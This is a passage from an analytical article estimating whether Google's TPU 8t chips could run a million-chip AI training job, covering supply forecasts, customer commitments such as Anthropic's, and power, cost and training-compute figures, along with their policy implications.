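Even a reliable count of TPU 8t silicon would overstate what Google could put into a training cluster, because TPU 8tx uses the same silicon and chips in TPU 8tx systems are unavailable for 9,600-chip superpods. Tom's Hardware reports that Google connects TPU 8tx in the Boardfly layout instead of a torus. Google built it for customers such as governments and regulated companies. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) reports that TPU 8tx has a hardware secure enclave that isolates sensitive data and model weights during processing. Google Cloud recommends TPU 8tx for small-scale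 training.

Customers may also face a software limit. Google Cloud says that Google Kubernetes Engine, its service for managing large groups of machines, supports deployments of up to 130,000 nodes. With four chips per node, as on Ironwood, that comes to 520,000 chips. A customer would need at least two such deployments for a million-chip job, joined by Pathways or something like it. Google's own training jobs don't have to run on Google Kubernetes Engine, so this limit may not apply to them.

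### Orders for a million chips

In October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to use up to a million TPUs. This agreement is easy to confuse with Google's claim because the number is the same. Design Drifter's blog post *Broadcom Reveals $21 Billion Mystery Customer* (2025) calls the chips an "AI cluster" that will consume over a gigawatt (GW, a billion watts).

But the agreement is about chip supply. Anthropic is buying 400,000 Ironwood chips for its own facilities, and if those count toward the million, up to 600,000 remain for Anthropic to rent from Google. A single training job is unlikely to use chips split between two companies' buildings. Design Drifter adds that Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, partly to avoid depending on a single supplier.

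Other large TPU commitments have followed. The numbers in the table come from the April analysis by Tom's Hardware, except for the two chip counts in the first row.

| Customer | Reported size | Timing | Known conditions or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first agreement | Up to 1 million TPUs, about 1 GW | During 2026 | Probably includes the 400,000 Ironwood chips |
| Anthropic, further commitment | 3.5 GW | From 2027 | Comes on top of the first |
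| Meta | 500,000–800,000 TPUs | By 2027 | Depends on initial testing |
| Apple | About $1 billion a year | Not stated | Runs Siri requests on Gemini |

Apple's arrangement is for inference rather than training. Meta's could support large training runs, but the estimate assumes that the first tests go well. Anthropic's second commitment is the most relevant because 3.5 GW would be enough for well over a million chips, though the commitment doesn't specify how many of them would be used together on one model.

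Most customers are much smaller. Vahdat wrote in November that TPUs had nearly 100 customers, including frontier labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. A success story on Google Cloud's product page features Lightricks, which trains video models with 13 billion weights and reports linear scaling across "thousands of TPU cores", a few thousandths of the scale in Google's claim.

Google is the company most likely to run a million-chip job. Ghoshal (2026) reports in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google has begun selling TPUs as hardware but still keeps most of them. Google also has its Pathways software, the network links between its sites, and experience training Gemini in several data centers at once.

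### Are there enough chips?

Supply shouldn't be an obstacle for much longer. Investment analysts forecast total TPU shipments in the millions, though their figures vary a good deal. MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026) quotes the bank UBS on shipments in 2026, and *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reports a forecast for 2027. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) and an investor news item, *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units*, look ahead to 2028.

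| Source | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, quoted by MEXC | 3.7 million | | |
| *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units* | 4.3 million | | Over 35 million |
| Duprey | | 8.8 million | |
| TechSpot | | | Up to 15 million |

The two figures for 2028 differ by more than a factor of two and may count different things, so neither is a good basis for planning. The estimates for 2026 are closer together, and a million chips would be about a quarter of that year's TPUs of all kinds. At the third-quarter rate, Broadcom would ship a million in just under four months.

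The cost doesn't rule out a million-TPU cluster either. The news feed of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, puts the price of a TPU at $10,500 to $15,000, though it isn't the strongest source. At that price, a million TPUs would cost $10.5–15 billion, not counting servers, networks and buildings. That price dates from February 2026, before TPU 8t, so the newer chip may cost more.

The harder decision for Google is how to allocate the chips. A million-chip training job would use a quarter of one year's production, making those chips unavailable to paying customers and Google's own products while it ran.

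### How much power would it need?

Google hasn't published the power consumption of a TPU 8t, but its other claims allow a rough estimate:

1. Anthropic's first agreement allows up to a million chips and over 1 GW. That is at least 1 kilowatt per chip for the whole site, including servers, networks and cooling. If Anthropic takes fewer than a million chips for that gigawatt, each accounts for more.
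2. TPU 8t's peak speed is 12.6 petaFLOP/s and Ironwood's is 4.6, a ratio of about 2.7.
3. Google claims up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt. A chip that is 2.7 times as fast and twice as efficient uses about 1.4 times as much power.
4. A million TPU 8t chips would therefore need very roughly 1.4 GW.

The second step compares TPU 8t's peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic with Ironwood's in 8-bit. In 8-bit arithmetic, TPU 8t is only about 1.4 times as fast. If Google also measured efficiency in 8-bit arithmetic, a TPU 8t would use about 30% less power than an Ironwood, and the cluster would need only 0.7 GW. That seems too low for a faster chip with more memory and twice the link bandwidth. The higher estimate is more believable, but it could still be too low, since Google says "up to" twice the efficiency.

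At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a full Virgo fabric of 134,000 chips needs about 190 megawatts. Eight sites with 125,000 chips each would need 175 megawatts per site, which is far easier to find than 1.4 gigawatts in one place. Lin also says power emerges as the constraint as Google's TPU systems grow.

Anthropic's additional 3.5 GW would run about 2.5 million chips at the same power per chip. Anthropic alone has committed to more than twice the power a million-chip cluster would need, though some of it may go to TPUs newer than TPU 8t.

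### What could a million chips train?

At 40% of their 8-bit peak, the rate assumed in earlier examples, a million chips perform about $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations per second. They would complete $10^{26}$ operations in about 11 hours and $2 \times 10^{28}$ in 90 days.

In December 2026, Anthropic gave a figure for real models that can be compared with these totals. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing power Claude needs and that some models used far less than $10^{26}$. A LessWrong forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*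 (2026), adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and in a comment on that post, Vladimir Nesov suggests that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. Nesov's working figure for Fable 5.0 is $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and Nesov guesses $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ for a bigger model in 2027. These are one commentator's estimates, based partly on Anthropic's model prices, and Nesov had just lowered several earlier ones in response to Anthropic's disclosure.

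The table shows how long TPU 8t would take for runs of these sizes. It assumes perfect scaling and no failures.

| Training run | Operations | Time on a million chips | Time on one Virgo fabric | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | $10^{26}$ | 11 hours | 3.4 days | 5,100 |
| Claude Fable 5.0, Nesov's guess | $3 \times 10^{26}$ | 33 hours | 10 days | 15,300 |
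| A larger model in 2027, Nesov's guess | $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ | 7 days | 7 weeks | 77,000 |
| A 90-day run on the full cluster | $2 \times 10^{28}$ | 3 months | 1.9 years | 1 million |

About half a superpod could train a typical 2026 Claude model in three months. The training run guessed for 2027 would still fit in a single data center. Nesov counts the operations for both runs in 16-bit arithmetic. If TPU 8t runs at half its 8-bit speed in that format, the time or number of chips estimated for each run would double. The 2027 model would then need about 153,000 chips to finish training in 90 days, slightly more than one fabric contains.

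The 11-hour figure is also unrealistic for an actual training run. A run that short would hit the batch-size limits described earlier, so most of the million chips would add little speed.

backslashN draws a conclusion for policy from the same disclosure. Many proposals for international agreements on AI rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model takes only $10^{26}$ operations, a developer could train one on a cluster far smaller than anything in Google's announcement. McCandlish makes a related point about regulation, according to IT之家. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California AI law, it described $10^{26}$ operations as a starting point for regulation, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$. A million TPU 8t chips could pass the lower threshold in about an hour and the higher one overnight.

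### Would anyone run a job that large?

Google's claim may mean that it is preparing for much bigger models. A 90-day run on the full cluster would use about 200 times as much computation as the upper limit for most Claude models of 2026. According to IT之家, Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it doesn't have their data. If it's right, other developers may already be closer to needing that much computation.

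Nesov's guesses imply that the largest runs grow about fivefold each generation. If a generation takes a year and the growth continues, a run of $2 \times 10^{28}$ operations would come in 2028 or 2029. That is soon enough that Google could be designing networks for it now. The run probably wouldn't use TPU 8t, because Google will have newer chips by then and will need fewer of them for the same work.

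A run of that size also needs a large enough model. The mixture-of-experts model from the earlier examples uses 200 billion weights for each token, so $2 \times 10^{28}$ operations would process about 17,000 trillion tokens, roughly 170 times the 100-trillion-token training set in those examples. To use the cluster well, a developer would have to train a much larger model, such as a dense one with 13 trillion weights, the size given by the usual rule of thumb.

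Such a model would be expensive to run, because the computation per token grows with the number of weights in use. Nesov now guesses that Claude Opus 4.x uses about 450 billion weights per token, so the 13-trillion-weight model would need about 29 times as much computation per token. A company that serves its models to millions of people has a strong reason to train a smaller model for longer, or to improve it in other ways.

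Better algorithms could either weaken or strengthen the case for training on a million TPUs. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress in AI to algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 gave about the same benefit as tripling the computation. If so, a model as good as Fable 5.0 would take $10^{26}$ operations instead of $3 \times 10^{26}$, and a Virgo fabric could train it in 3.4 days instead of 10. But the same methods would also make a run of $2 \times 10^{28}$ operations more productive, which could make it more attractive to a company that already had the chips.

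Developers might also agree to hold back. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Labs would commit not to pass each limit until they got better at understanding and monitoring their AI systems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply, welcomes shared measures but points out drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Nesov mentions that Anthropic has already put off one pre-training run until January 2027. A 200-fold increase in computation would be hard to reconcile with limits like these.

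### A shared pool of chips

The other reading is that a million TPUs would mostly run separate jobs. In 90 days they could complete about 196 training runs of $10^{26}$ operations each, or about two a day. Each run would fit inside one data center, so it wouldn't need to exchange gradients with another site.

Anthropic's spending supports this reading. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A run of $10^{26}$ operations would cost about $24 million, assuming 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic and the estimated $1.60 per hour that Anthropic pays for an Ironwood chip. The quarter's spending would have paid for around 400 such runs. Even if a real run costs ten times as much, final training runs for a few released models account for a small part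 of the total. The rest must go to things such as experiments, abandoned runs and serving customers.

At $1.60 per chip-hour, a 90-day run on a million chips would cost about $3.5 billion, more than a third of what Anthropic spent on all its computing in that quarter. TPU 8t will probably cost more per hour than Ironwood, which would make the run more expensive. Google pays less for its own chips but would give up the income from renting them out.

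Some of the growth in demand comes from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on that index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had the better pre-training result. The two companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons between them are loose, but within each company models clearly improved a lot without better pre-training. Reinforcement learning can use chips at many sites with little communication between sites. For most Claude models of 2026, though, reinforcement learning and everything else fitted within the $10^{26}$ total.

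AI systems also use chips to do research, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says they have begun to automate more of the work of building new AI systems. Research agents need chips for their own thinking and for their experiments. These experiments are usually much smaller than a final training run, and a company can run thousands at once.

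In Vahdat's November account, TPUs train and serve Gemini, run AI agents, provide services to cloud customers and operate in customers' own data centers. Google Cloud describes TPU 8t as a chip for pre-training and also for "embedding-heavy workloads", which mainly means recommendation systems. A model that ranks videos on YouTube keeps most of its weights in lookup tables, which can reach a petabyte, according to StorageReview. TPU 8t has circuits called SparseCores for fetching small pieces of those tables. Google would have plenty of work for many TPU 8t chips even if it never trained a language model on more than one fabric.

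Google's manufacturing plans also reflect the demand for inference. Tom's Hardware cites a report by research firm TrendForce that MediaTek, which is understood to design TPU 8i, has booked advanced packaging capacity for 20,000 wafers. This packaging joins chips to their memory. MediaTek's allocation could grow to 150,000 wafers by 2027.

Running these jobs as a shared pool doesn't require near-linear scaling to a million chips. Google would need good networks inside each data center and software that assigns chips to jobs and reassigns them when priorities change. The fast links between sites would matter much less, though they would let Google occasionally combine several fabrics for a job too big for one.
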